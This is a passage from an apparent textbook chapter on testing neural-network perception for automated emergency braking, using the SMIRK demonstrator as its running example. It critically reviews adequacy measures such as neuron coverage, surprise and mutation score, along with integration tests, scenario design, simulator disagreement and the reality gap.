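If the toy network had learned from the three shapes in the table, the cone's trace would be (0.6, 0, 0). The nearest trace classed as a pedestrian is (0.8, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.2. From there, the nearest trace of the other class is (0, 0.6, 0), at a distance of 1. The cone's surprise is therefore 0.2. A large box with $h = 0.7$ and $w = 0.9$ has the trace (0, 0.2, 0.6) and a surprise of 0.72, although the network correctly reports nothing. The cone causes an error but is less surprising than the box, because the network responds to the cone almost as it does to a pedestrian.

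Kim, Feldt and Yoo score a whole test set by dividing the range of surprise from 0 to an upper limit into equal intervals and calculating the share that contain at least one test. With a limit of 1 and five intervals, the cone and the large box cover two intervals, or 40%. The limit is necessary because surprise is unbounded, and beyond some point an image is irrelevant to the task.

They found that retraining on altered images ranging from low to high surprise improved accuracy on such images by up to 77.5%. This supports using surprise to choose training data, but it is weaker evidence about test sets. Zhang and colleagues called for research on how surprise relates to errors on natural images. The distance-based version of the measure needs at least two classes, so it doesn't transfer directly to a detector like SMIRK's, which looks only for pedestrians.

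### Mutation score

In mutation testing, each copy of a model with a planted fault is a *mutant*, and a test set *kills* it if the copy's output differs from the original's on at least one test. Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, define the score as

$$MS = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{non-equivalent mutants}}$$

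An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. Equivalent mutants are hard to identify, and *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a tool that runs many adequacy measures, divides the number of killed mutants by the total, including equivalent ones.

The toy network has three obvious mutants, each with one hidden neuron switched off. Without $n_1$, the network misses the standing pedestrian, and without $n_3$, it misses the one with outstretched arms. Without $n_2$, the sum for the low box rises from −0.6 to 0, which is still below 0.5, so the answer doesn't change and this mutant survives. The three tests have a neuron coverage of 100% but a mutation score of 67%.

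Adding the large box to the tests raises the mutation score to 100%. The box's sum is 0.4 in the original network, which detects no pedestrian, and 0.6 in the surviving mutant, which does. The mutation score has therefore helped find a missing test that could reveal ghost braking. It still hasn't helped find the cone, because mutants measure whether tests can detect damage to the network, and the network's error with cones was there from the start.

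Engineers can change the trained network directly, for example by shuffling some of its weights, or they can plant a fault in the training program or data and train again. The second method is closer to the mistakes developers make. However, retraining with a different random seed changes some answers even when there is no fault, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the planted fault had an effect. A fair comparison needs several trained copies of each version.

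Mutation testing takes a lot of computation. Running 101 mutants on SMIRK's verification data would require about 21 million image evaluations. Ghanbari and colleagues save time by reusing calculations. If a mutant differs from the original only from the eighth layer on, its first seven layers give the same results as the original's, so the program calculates those results once and stores them. On 15 models this cut the time by 45% on average without changing the score. Two faster methods cut it by 64% and 89%, but their scores contain errors. The software handles only classifiers built with the Keras library, so it wouldn't run on SMIRK's detector.

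### The dispute over neuron coverage

The early evidence for neuron coverage was indirect. DeepXplore's inputs reached 34% higher coverage than the same number of random inputs, and Tian and colleagues found that changes in coverage correlated with changes in steering angle. But DeepXplore searched for coverage and errors at the same time, so its results don't show which goal produced the errors. A change in steering angle may be the right response to a changed road rather than an error.

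*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised the first of these objections to coverage criteria in general. It attributed the reported successes to the search for *adversarial examples*, images with small changes chosen to cause an error. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues studied models retrained on images from a generator that maximises coverage. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that model quality did not rise with coverage and that the generator was less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack.

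Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test. To two standard attacks, they added a term that rewards more even activation across the neurons of a layer, which raises coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks that recognised handwritten digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three properties of a good test set, counting those of 0.7 or higher as strong.

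| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Causes more errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Looks more natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Leads to a more even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The last property got worse because some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage tends to favour those classes. In one experiment with an equal number of each handwritten digit, the network classified 45% of the altered images as an 8.

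The attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the extra term and 35% of the time at its highest weight. Some decline was expected because a search with two goals usually does worse on the first. The study is strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage. It provides less evidence about ordinary photographs, where a test set with higher coverage might still find more faults than another of the same size. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using coverage as the objective but don't claim that it is useless.

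Supporters of coverage have mostly replied by improving the measure. Gerasimou and colleagues, writing before that study appeared, objected that neuron coverage counts a neuron even if it supports the wrong class. They trace each decision back through the network to find the neurons that contribute most, group each neuron's typical values into clusters, and measure how many combinations of clusters the tests reach. Counting these combinations is more sensible, but their number grows very quickly. Ten neurons with three clusters each have 59,049 combinations, and each image covers only one. As with earlier measures, the evidence for this one was that it was higher for test sets with adversarial examples than for the original ones.

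In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed *neural coverage*, which measures how widely neurons' values spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that adding tests can lower neural coverage, so it lacks a basic property of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4%. A single layer also contributed over 89% of the total score.

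Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also objected to how Yuan and colleagues had evaluated the measure. That evaluation assumed that a good criterion must rank an ordinary test set above a set of slightly altered images that cause no errors. On one classifier, however, the altered images killed 46 of 101 mutants and the ordinary ones 44. This result undermines the assumption that the altered set must be worse, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that it is better. Two of the critics helped to invent surprise adequacy and three others built the tool that produced the mutants, so they have an interest in the dispute, but the arithmetic on variance is correct.

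*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys research on coverage, which is still producing new criteria, but practitioners have trouble using them. Kao and colleagues built ADEPT partly because engineers in an interview study had complained that the available tools were hard to install and worked in incompatible ways.

Plain neuron coverage no longer looks defensible as a target for test generation or as a stopping rule. Surprise is a reasonable way to choose which images to label next if it can be calculated fast enough, which it couldn't for Axis. Mutation score has the strongest support as a measure of test sets, partly by analogy with conventional code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites studies in which mutation-based criteria correlated more strongly with fault detection than statement or branch coverage did. Of the older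 methods, metamorphic tests with an exact rule, such as mirroring, are still useful because they need no labels and their failures are easy to check.

### What a criterion would have to predict

A safety case needs evidence about whether a test set would have exposed a dangerous fault. An adequacy score can provide such evidence only if test sets with higher scores expose more of these faults. Checking this requires comparing test sets of the same size, because larger sets tend to have higher coverage and also find more faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend evaluating adequacy criteria against real faults or, since no comprehensive collection of those exists for neural networks, against planted ones.

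Neuron coverage should be judged by how well it correlates with the number of distinct faults that valid images within the ODD reveal. Success against adversarial examples is a poor substitute, at least for a system like SMIRK whose hazards don't involve an attacker. A team could test the correlation using a fault from SMIRK's history, in which a detector trained without the cylinder images mistakes basic shapes for people. The team could assemble many test sets of 1,000 images for this detector, some with shapes and some without. If neuron coverage were no higher for the sets that expose the fault, it would not help decide whether SMIRK's tests are adequate.

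Surprise would have to correlate with the rate of dangerous errors on unaltered images. Among pedestrians within 80 metres, for example, the detector should miss surprising ones more often than familiar ones. Surprise would be even more useful if it still predicted misses among pedestrians of the same size and distance, since testers can already select small and distant pedestrians without looking inside the network. Test sets that cover more of the range of surprise values should reveal more groups that the detector handles poorly, such as distant children.

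Using mutation score as a measure of adequacy would require evidence that test sets that kill more artificial mutants are also better at detecting models spoiled by real mistakes, such as training data without children or badly placed bounding boxes. The mutants would also need to be weighted by hazard. Suppose that five of 100 mutants miss pedestrians 20 metres ahead. For SMIRK's purposes, a test set that kills only those five is better than one that kills only the other 95.

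## Unit and integration tests around the model

SMIRK consists of two trained networks and five pieces of ordinary Python code, and a bug in the code can make even a perfect network useless. Model tests and adequacy measures mostly do not cover this code.

A unit test around a learned component might test the class that prepares camera images for the network, a single step of the training program, or a rule that filters detections, such as SMIRK's rule that pedestrians don't fly. For most units, the tester can write down the right answer in advance, as with Kästner's date function. SMIRK's developers maintain unit tests for their Python classes but don't describe them in the paper that presents the safety case.

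### Faults that accuracy scores miss

An accuracy score can miss a fault in code that never runs during the model test. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an example from Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The example is a unit test for a function that removes outdated radar objects. The test first supplies one object at time zero and checks that the function keeps it. It then moves the sensor's clock to 0.7 seconds, adds a second object and checks that only one is left. If this function failed, the car might brake for someone who had already left the road. A score on stored camera images would not reveal the failure, because the images contain no radar objects.

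This test seems to have a bug. In the printed code, the line that should set the new object's time to 0.7 seconds changes the old object's time instead, so the function presumably removes the wrong object. The test still passes because it only counts the remaining objects.

A fault can also affect training and testing equally. Suppose the class that prepares SMIRK's images swaps red and blue. Both training and testing then use swapped images, so the network's recall hardly drops. Problems begin when a different program in the car delivers the colours in the right order. A unit test that passes one red pixel through the class would find the fault immediately.

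### What open-source projects test

Openja and colleagues studied which tests developers write. They started with 29,972 projects on GitHub and took the 500 most popular. Of these, 138 contained a trained model, had at least five test files and had been active for at least a year. Keeping only the projects with tests in Python or C/C++ left 11. This last step removed 127 projects, which is odd because the researchers describe these as the main languages for such software.

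The 11 projects include Apollo, a speech recogniser, a document archive and a small object detector for phones. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,588 test cases from the projects and sorted them by hand into 13 types. On average, 29.2% of a project's test cases were unit tests, 27% tested the model and 18.4% tested the data. System tests accounted for 8.3% and integration tests for 6.1%. The remaining types, such as API tests and regression tests, each made up less than 5%.

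Software engineers often compare such figures with the *test pyramid*, which the programmer Mike Cohn introduced. It has many unit tests at the bottom, fewer integration tests above them and very few tests of the whole product at the top. Unit tests are fast, and when one fails, the engineer knows where to look.

The 11 projects fit the pyramid only partly. Unit tests are the largest group, and end-to-end tests round to 0%. But the original pyramid has no layer for tests of models and data, which together make up 45% of the test cases. The projects also have fewer integration tests than system tests, the reverse of the pyramid's order. In the computer-vision projects, only 1.2% of test cases are integration tests. Riccio and colleagues' survey showed that researchers have also neglected integration testing.

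These percentages call for some caution because they count test cases, and one system test can involve a long simulated drive while a unit test takes a millisecond. The requirement of five test files also excluded the projects that test least. A table in the paper reports integration tests in 33% of the projects, but the text reports them in at least 90%. Several percentages in that table fit nine projects better than 11, so the table may be left over from an earlier version of the study.

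### SMIRK's detector and its safety cage

SMIRK's safety cage filters the detector's output, and the two depend closely on each other. Borg and colleagues first gave the cage's autoencoder the entire camera image, but the background dominated the result so much that the autoencoder could not pick out the basic shapes. They then tried several ways of cutting out the detected object. The best one stretches the contents of the detector's box to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data. If the mean squared difference between this picture and the autoencoder's copy exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection. A badly placed box could therefore make SMIRK reject a pedestrian who resembles those in the training data, and testing either network alone would not reveal this.

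Borg and colleagues ran the detector and the autoencoder together on the verification data. They report the results under model testing, although a test of two parts together is a small integration test.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
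| Hits per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder brought the false positives below the limit by rejecting all the cubes and pyramids, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, every one of them within 50 metres. Misses at that distance rose from 165 to 2,927. (One table prints 2,972, probably a slip, since 165 and 2,762 add up to 2,927.)

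Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all the requirements, but for the last row of the table, this depends on which limit applies. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1% can have more. The results section uses a limit of 3% instead, without explanation. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the autoencoder it meets only the 3% limit.

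The added misses also fall very unevenly on the three people in the verification data:

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with autoencoder | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road worker (the "male" slice) | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The road worker is the only man in these data, so the "male" slice covers only him. On the internal test data, the autoencoder added ten misses for the man and 11 for the woman, so the cause is more likely to be the road worker's clothes than his sex. The autoencoder had learned from three people in casual or business clothes. It worked as intended when it rejected someone who looked different, even though drivers should expect to find road workers on a road.

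This is not visible in a check against the 7% limit because the limit applies to everyone together. If the man and the woman appear equally often within 50 metres, which the scripted scenarios make very likely, the component missed the road worker in about 8.4% of the images at that distance, which is above the limit. Borg and colleagues did check the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome slice, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. That choice made sense for the detector alone, but once the autoencoder was attached, a different slice was the most troublesome at close range.

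The problem did not appear in the internal test data, where the autoencoder added only 20 misses within 50 metres. The developers therefore had good reason to think that the cage barely reduced detection performance.

Counting single images may also understate the harm, because SMIRK ignores an object permanently after rejecting it once. The road worker appears in 616 scenarios, so the 2,546 added misses average about four per scenario. SMIRK would lose him at some point in every scenario if the misses were spread evenly, but in only 50 scenarios if they were concentrated there, and the published totals fit either case. Those totals probably don't include the effect of permanent rejection. Some figures walk away from the camera and, once rejected, would stay lost beyond 50 metres, yet the autoencoder removed no detections at that distance. SMIRK did brake for the road worker in simulated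 drives, but only four of the 25 scripted drives with pedestrians include him.

### Choosing the unit to which a requirement applies

SMIRK's requirements apply to the "pedestrian recognition component", which contains both networks and the code that connects and checks them. If they had applied to the detector alone, the team would have had to reject it for its false positives, and would not have had to count the pedestrians that the safety cage discards.

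The choice matters most when someone combines figures from different assemblies. A company could report the false positives of the detector with its autoencoder (0.015%) and the misses of the detector alone (0.18%). Both numbers would be correct, but neither configuration achieves both. With the autoencoder attached, misses within 50 metres are almost 18 times as frequent.

A requirement on detections should therefore apply to the smallest assembly whose output the rest of the system acts on, and every figure used to check it should come from that assembly. In SMIRK this is the whole component, because the car brakes only for detections that pass the cage. The slices also need retesting on the whole component. Separate tests of the parts are still useful for finding causes: without the detector's own figures, nobody could tell that the autoencoder made the component miss the road worker.

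By this standard, even the published figures are slightly incomplete, because they cover the two networks but not the rule engine, the code that applies the hand-written plausibility rules. If one of these rules wrongly rejected detections of a running child, those misses would not appear in the table.

### Sensors that fail separately or together

SMIRK uses its radar and camera in sequence, so a failure of either can prevent braking. Its tests are weak evidence about the radar because the developers gave every pedestrian the same simulated radar signature and every basic shape the same simple spherical one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results.

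Many self-driving systems use *sensor fusion*. Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, observe the same scene, and software merges their results. In principle, each sensor can make up for faults in the other. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked how well this works in Apollo. They simulated 16 camera faults, such as raindrops on the lens, and eight lidar faults, such as a housing knocked out of line by a bumpy road. The tests run all of Apollo, so they are system tests by scope, but their purpose is to find out how well the parts tolerate each other's errors.

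They ran 100 traffic scenarios with and without each fault. They counted a violation only if the car without the fault got through the same scenario safely, which rules out crashes that would have happened anyway. A search program also varied each fault's details, such as the angle of the rain streaks, to make the drive as dangerous as possible.

Sensor fusion protected the car much better against camera faults than against lidar faults. Lidar faults caused between 51 and 95 violations on average, and camera faults between 0.2 and 34.2. Tilting the lidar caused 95, compared with 0.6 for tilting the camera. Apollo relies on the lidar to locate obstacles, and the fusion software could not use the camera to correct the lidar's wrong distances.

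It also worked poorly when one cause affected both sensors. Strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at once, and this combination led to far more violations. Testing only one sensor failure at a time would miss this problem.

The counts come from a search program looking for the worst case, so they don't measure how often a fault would cause trouble on the road. They also include red-light violations, blocking other traffic and failing to arrive. Tian and colleagues repeated some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average they reproduced 60% of the violations involving a covered lens and 92% of those involving strong light. This is good evidence that the simulated failures were not just artefacts of the simulator. But they only repeated scenarios that had failed in simulation, so the experiment could not reveal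 dangerous faults that the simulator had missed.

### Retesting after one module changes

If SMIRK's developers retrain the detector with images of road workers, they have to decide which existing tests to rerun. Software engineers call this *regression test selection*. For ordinary code, a tool can record which files each test uses and rerun only the tests that depend on a changed file.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* that selecting regression tests by which files have changed doesn't work for retrained networks. Retraining left the source code unchanged but always changed the network's weights file. Selection based on source files therefore chose no tests, while selection based on the weights file chose all of them.

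The researchers looked for a better approach using a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg into a hole. Four learned modules run in turn to reach, grasp, lift and place. They trained four versions of each module and tested 48 replacements of a single module. They counted 24 of these replacements as regressions because the robot's success rate fell in 23 cases and stayed the same in one.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Regressions missed | Share of full retests needed |
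|---|---|---|---|
| Test the new module alone | 36 of 48 | 11 of 24 | 0% |
| Retest the whole sequence | 36 of 48 | 12 of 24 | 100% |
| Retest the whole sequence only if the old and new modules score within 10 percentage points of each other | 39 of 48 | 9 of 24 | 50% |

Retesting everything was no better than testing one module, mostly because of how regressions were defined. The reference verdict counted any drop in success as a regression, whereas the full retest tolerated drops of less than 5 percentage points. All 12 of the full retest's errors were on drops of that size. With 30 trials per measurement instead of 100, the full retest was right in 87.5% of cases and the module test in 64.6%. The table is therefore weak support for skipping full retests of a safety function, and even the mixed method missed more than a third of the regressions.

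The modules differed widely in how much they affected success, which is the most useful finding for other systems. One version of the reaching module completed the task 88% of the time when it controlled the robot alone, while no other module exceeded 32%. Replacing that version lowered the whole sequence's success rate by 31 to 59 percentage points. In a second task, opening a door, a strong module for the last step could not make up for a failure at an earlier step.

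As in the robot arm, SMIRK's networks work in sequence. The cage, an autoencoder, receives only what the detector has found, so a better cage can't recover a missed pedestrian. Retraining the detector on road workers might raise its score in the model test, but the old autoencoder, trained only on the three original figures, would still reject road workers. The developers would have to retrain the autoencoder as well, choose a new threshold and check that it still rejects cones.

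## System tests in simulation and on the road

Retraining might fix SMIRK's trouble with road workers, but confirming this requires a system test, in which someone drives the simulated car at a road worker and sees whether it stops. In an acceptance test, a customer would judge the result. SMIRK is a research demonstrator without a customer, and Borg and colleagues report only system tests.

### From a requirement to a scripted drive

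SMIRK's top-level requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This requirement covers countless situations, so the testers listed the features that might matter. They divided each feature into *equivalence classes*, ranges within which they expected SMIRK to behave the same way.

| Feature | Pedestrian scenarios | Object scenarios |
|---|---|---|
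| Starting point | Left of the road, centre, right of the road | The same three |
| Distance ahead of the car | Under 25 m, 25–50 m, over 50 m | The same three |
| Appearance | Six human figures | Sphere, cube, cone, pyramid |
| Speed | 0, 1 or 3 m/s | The same three |
| Direction | Towards the car, diagonally towards, across, diagonally away, away | Not varied |
| Speed of the car | Under 10 m/s, 10–15 m/s, 15–20 m/s | The same three |

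This gives 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations for pedestrians and 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 324 for objects.

A simulator can't run a range such as "25 to 50 metres", so each pedestrian script sets an exact distance and car speed that lead to a collision unless SMIRK brakes. The simulator then supplies the oracle. If the car hits a person with SMIRK switched off, SMIRK should brake when it is switched on, but it should not brake for a cone.

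The testers recorded when the radar's estimate of the time to collision first fell below 4 seconds, when braking began, and how far away the pedestrian was at both moments. They also recorded the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, whether the two collided and, if so, at what speed.

### A gap in the pairwise coverage

Borg and colleagues used *pairwise testing* to avoid running every combination. This method requires every pair of values from two different features to occur together in at least one test. The tests must include a child meeting a fast car and a child walking diagonally, but they need not include a child walking diagonally in front of a fast car. The method assumes that most failures depend on one or two features rather than on a rare combination of three or more. A program for generating such sets reduced the 2,430 pedestrian combinations to 25 scenarios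 and the 324 object combinations to 13.

Six pedestrian appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them because it has a single pedestrian moving in one direction. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 30 scenarios. Borg and colleagues write that the 25 scenarios cover all pairs, which is possible only if the testers ruled out some pairs beforehand.

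It makes sense to rule out some combinations. Someone standing still beside the road is not on a collision course. Someone who starts 5 metres to the side and walks at 1 metre per second needs about 4 seconds to get in front of the car, and by then a car at 15 metres per second has covered 60 metres. But none of this depends on what the pedestrian looks like, so if the businesswoman can run straight at the car, the other five figures can too.

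The published list covers 21 of the 30 pairs. All nine missing pairs involve a person facing straight towards or away from the car. Only the businesswoman runs straight towards the car, and that drive ended in the worse of SMIRK's two collisions.

The object scenarios have a different gap. Thirteen drives are enough in principle, since the two features with the most classes have 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. But the drives include no stationary object and none that starts on the road, although both are planned classes. They therefore omit a cone standing on the asphalt, which seems a likelier cause of ghost braking than a cone moving across the road.

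The testers also repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every number, so a distance of 20 metres could become anything from 18 to 22. This is an easy way to check that a result doesn't depend on one particular value, but it can't fill the gaps, because values of zero don't change. A stationary pedestrian stays stationary, and someone in the centre of the road stays exactly in the centre.

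The team may not have needed to limit its testing so strictly. It had already run more than 5,000 scripted scenes in the same simulator to produce its images, although the car was parked in those scenes.

### Twenty-five passes and two collisions

SMIRK passed every system test. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it began braking at the first frame after the radar's estimate of the time to collision fell below 4 seconds. It never braked for non-pedestrian objects, and it also passed the tests with randomly varied drives. The component took 22 milliseconds to process a typical image and 51.6 at most, well within the 100 milliseconds that the requirement of ten images per second allows.

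Yet the car hit the pedestrian in two drives. In one, the businesswoman started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. In the other, a woman in casual clothes started 15 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 11 metres per second and hit her at 3.11.

These drives count as passes because both the test and the requirement require only that SMIRK starts to brake. Borg and colleagues explain that the car should stop if it can and otherwise slow down to make the impact less severe, but neither the test nor the requirement sets a minimum speed reduction. A reduction of 0.01 metres per second would meet the requirement as worded, though it would make no practical difference to the pedestrian.

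Perception worked in both drives, as far as the measurements show. The detector found the woman, the safety cage accepted the detection, and SMIRK sent the command to brake. But a correct detection is useful only if the car still has enough time and distance to brake, which scores on single images don't measure.

The short distances don't fully explain the collisions, though. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. From 11 metres per second it stops within 7.6 metres, about half of the 15 metres available. In the other drive the gap closes at 16 + 3 = 19 metres per second, so after $t$ seconds of braking it has shrunk by

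$$19t - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8\,t^2$$

This reaches 20 metres after about 1.6 seconds, when the car has slowed to 3.4 metres per second. Instead, the car had barely slowed. Without braking, the impact comes after 1.05 seconds, so about a second must have passed before the brakes had any effect. The delay may have been in the radar tracking or in the brakes. SMIRK's measure of reaction time covers neither, because it runs only from the radar alarm to the order to brake.

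The running woman is also an odd test case. In an ordinary drive, SMIRK would have reacted to her at 4 × 19 = 76 metres. The script put her 20 metres away, but nothing in the ODD could have hidden her until then, and its pedestrians don't change speed or direction. The drive is still a useful test of what happens when an earlier part of the system detects someone too late, but it is weak evidence about normal driving on an empty country road.

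There are other reasons to read the results cautiously. More than half of the 25 drives began at 6 metres per second (22 km/h) or less, and only four began above 15 metres per second (54 km/h), although SMIRK may operate at up to 70 km/h. The results also don't match the plan. In 13 of the 24 scenarios with a planned speed class, the recorded speed is outside that class, though in one of them it is exactly on the boundary. In two scenarios the pedestrian should have started less than 25 metres ahead, but the smallest recorded distance is 32 or 33 metres. Perhaps the two lists number the drives differently. The running woman fits both lists, but the second collision is harder to understand, because according to the plan that pedestrian started well to the side of the road and walked at only 1 metre per second.

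SMIRK did not ghost-brake in any of 26 drives, 13 scripted and 13 varied, which is encouraging. But the objects in these drives were not a random sample of those SMIRK will meet, and even if they had been, 26 successes would be compatible with ghost braking in up to 11% of such encounters.

### Searching for failures

SMIRK's scenarios form a systematic grid, which Borg and colleagues consider a necessary starting point for a safety argument. Anyone can see what the grid covers and repeat the tests. Its weakness is that the testers choose all the points before the first drive. If the car stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian in one scenario, the grid doesn't call for a follow-up test in which she walks slightly faster.

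*Search-based testing* uses each result to choose the next test. As in the search for difficult test images, the program slightly changes the scenarios with the most promising fitness scores and reruns them. For SMIRK, the score could be the smallest distance to the pedestrian or, after a collision, the speed of impact. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used this method to search for failures of PeVi, the pedestrian detection system whose architecture SMIRK uses. To save simulator time, they used surrogate models, fast approximations that predict the outcome of a drive.

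Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, apply the method to software that keeps a car in its lane. They describe a road by ten numbers, the angles and lengths of its five segments. The fitness is the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane, and anything above 2.2 metres is a failure. The search starts with 20 random roads, then makes new ones by swapping the ends of two roads or by changing an angle or a length. It favours roads on which the car strays furthest. It also favours roads that differ from earlier ones, because otherwise it might keep finding the same sharp bend.

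A search is better than a grid at finding weaknesses that developers can repair, but worse at showing what works, because a search that finds no failures may have missed the scenarios that cause them. Neither method measures how often the system would fail on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that scenarios chosen to expose failures don't directly estimate failure rates in operation. The same applies to SMIRK's two collisions in 25 drives, since the testers set up every drive to end in a collision unless the car braked.

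### When simulators disagree

A search for tests that make the simulated car fail also finds failures caused by faults in the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues give an example in which one lane-keeping system drives the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG. Results can also change when the same test is repeated in the same simulator, for example because of small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software.

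Their remedy, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators during the search and scores it on four measures:

$$F(x) = \big(f_1(x),\; f_2(x),\; f_d(x),\; f_a(x)\big)$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ measure how far the car strays in each simulator, $f_d$ is the difference between the two, and $f_a$ is the distance from roads already tried. One road *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search ranks roads by dominance, so it moves towards roads on which both simulated cars fail by similar amounts.

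To check the results, Sorokin and colleagues drove a sample of the failing roads five more times in each simulator that the search hadn't used. They called a failure valid only if the car failed every time. With MultiSim, 70% of the sampled failures were valid on average. An older method that merges two separate searches reached 65%, and a search in a single simulator reached 47%. The rates varied widely around these averages. BeamNG and Donkey together reached 99% for one driving system and 25% for another.

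Part of the improvement follows from the design, because MultiSim has already discarded failures on which two simulators disagree, whereas a failure from a single-simulator search still has to recur in two others. The number of valid failures is a fairer comparison, and MultiSim's advantage on that measure is less consistent. For the simplest of the three driving systems, the best pair of simulators didn't find significantly more valid failures than any single one.

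The word "valid" also overstates what agreement between simulators shows. Udacity and Donkey share a game engine and a simplified model of physics, so they may share the same errors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes more generally that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with a physical test. A failure that simulators disagree on may also be real. If only the most realistic of three simulators shows a car leaving the road, a majority vote would discard a real danger. For safety work, it seems wiser to use agreement to decide which failures to investigate first, and to keep the rest for later investigation.

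### Four ways to mix simulation and reality

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated test and the same test in the real world. If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, a system passes in simulation, which gives its developers false confidence, and then fails on the road. If simulated conditions are harder, or unrealistic in some other way, the system fails only in simulation, and engineers spend time on a false alarm.

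Between pure simulation and real driving there are two hybrid arrangements:

| Set-up | What the driving software sees | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only simulation | Simulated sensor data | A simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | A real car, whose tracked position updates the simulation |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with simulated objects added | A real car, tracked in the same way |
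| Real driving | Real sensor data | A real car |

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared all four with a small model car on indoor tracks. Infrared cameras tracked the car's position 100 times per second, and a simulator contained a copy of the car and the rooms. The study tested two kinds of driving software. The end-to-end system is a single network trained on almost 180,000 images from the real car's camera. The modular system finds obstacles by grouping points measured by a depth sensor, and a separate planner chooses a path around them.

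The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches. The hard course had one in a bend and another immediately after it. A third course was in a different room that was not in the end-to-end network's training data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

| System and course | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
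|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Software-only simulation matched reality in the three cases where no failures occurred in any setting. In the other three, it once predicted failures that did not happen in reality and twice missed failures that did. Mixed-reality testing matched reality in all six cases. The samples are small, and for the modular system on the hard course, the difference between zero and four failures in eight runs could still be chance. The end-to-end results are harder to attribute to chance.

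To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of the sensor software's estimates. With this change, the real car completed all eight runs, as the simulated car already had. The planner and the steering were therefore adequate, and the failures came from perception. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied cleaner depth measurements than the real sensor did.

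They also measured the car's movements separately. Given the same steering commands, the real car turned left in a circle with a radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. On a sharp turn, the simulated car's path differed from the real one by 0.38 metres, compared with 0.01 metres for vehicle-in-the-loop. Such close agreement is to be expected, since vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the same physical car as real driving. But vehicle-in-the-loop was less accurate than simulation for braking, the movement that matters most for a system like SMIRK. The real car needed 18 centimetres to stop, while the simulated car needed 2 centimetres less and the car in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests needed 5 centimetres more.

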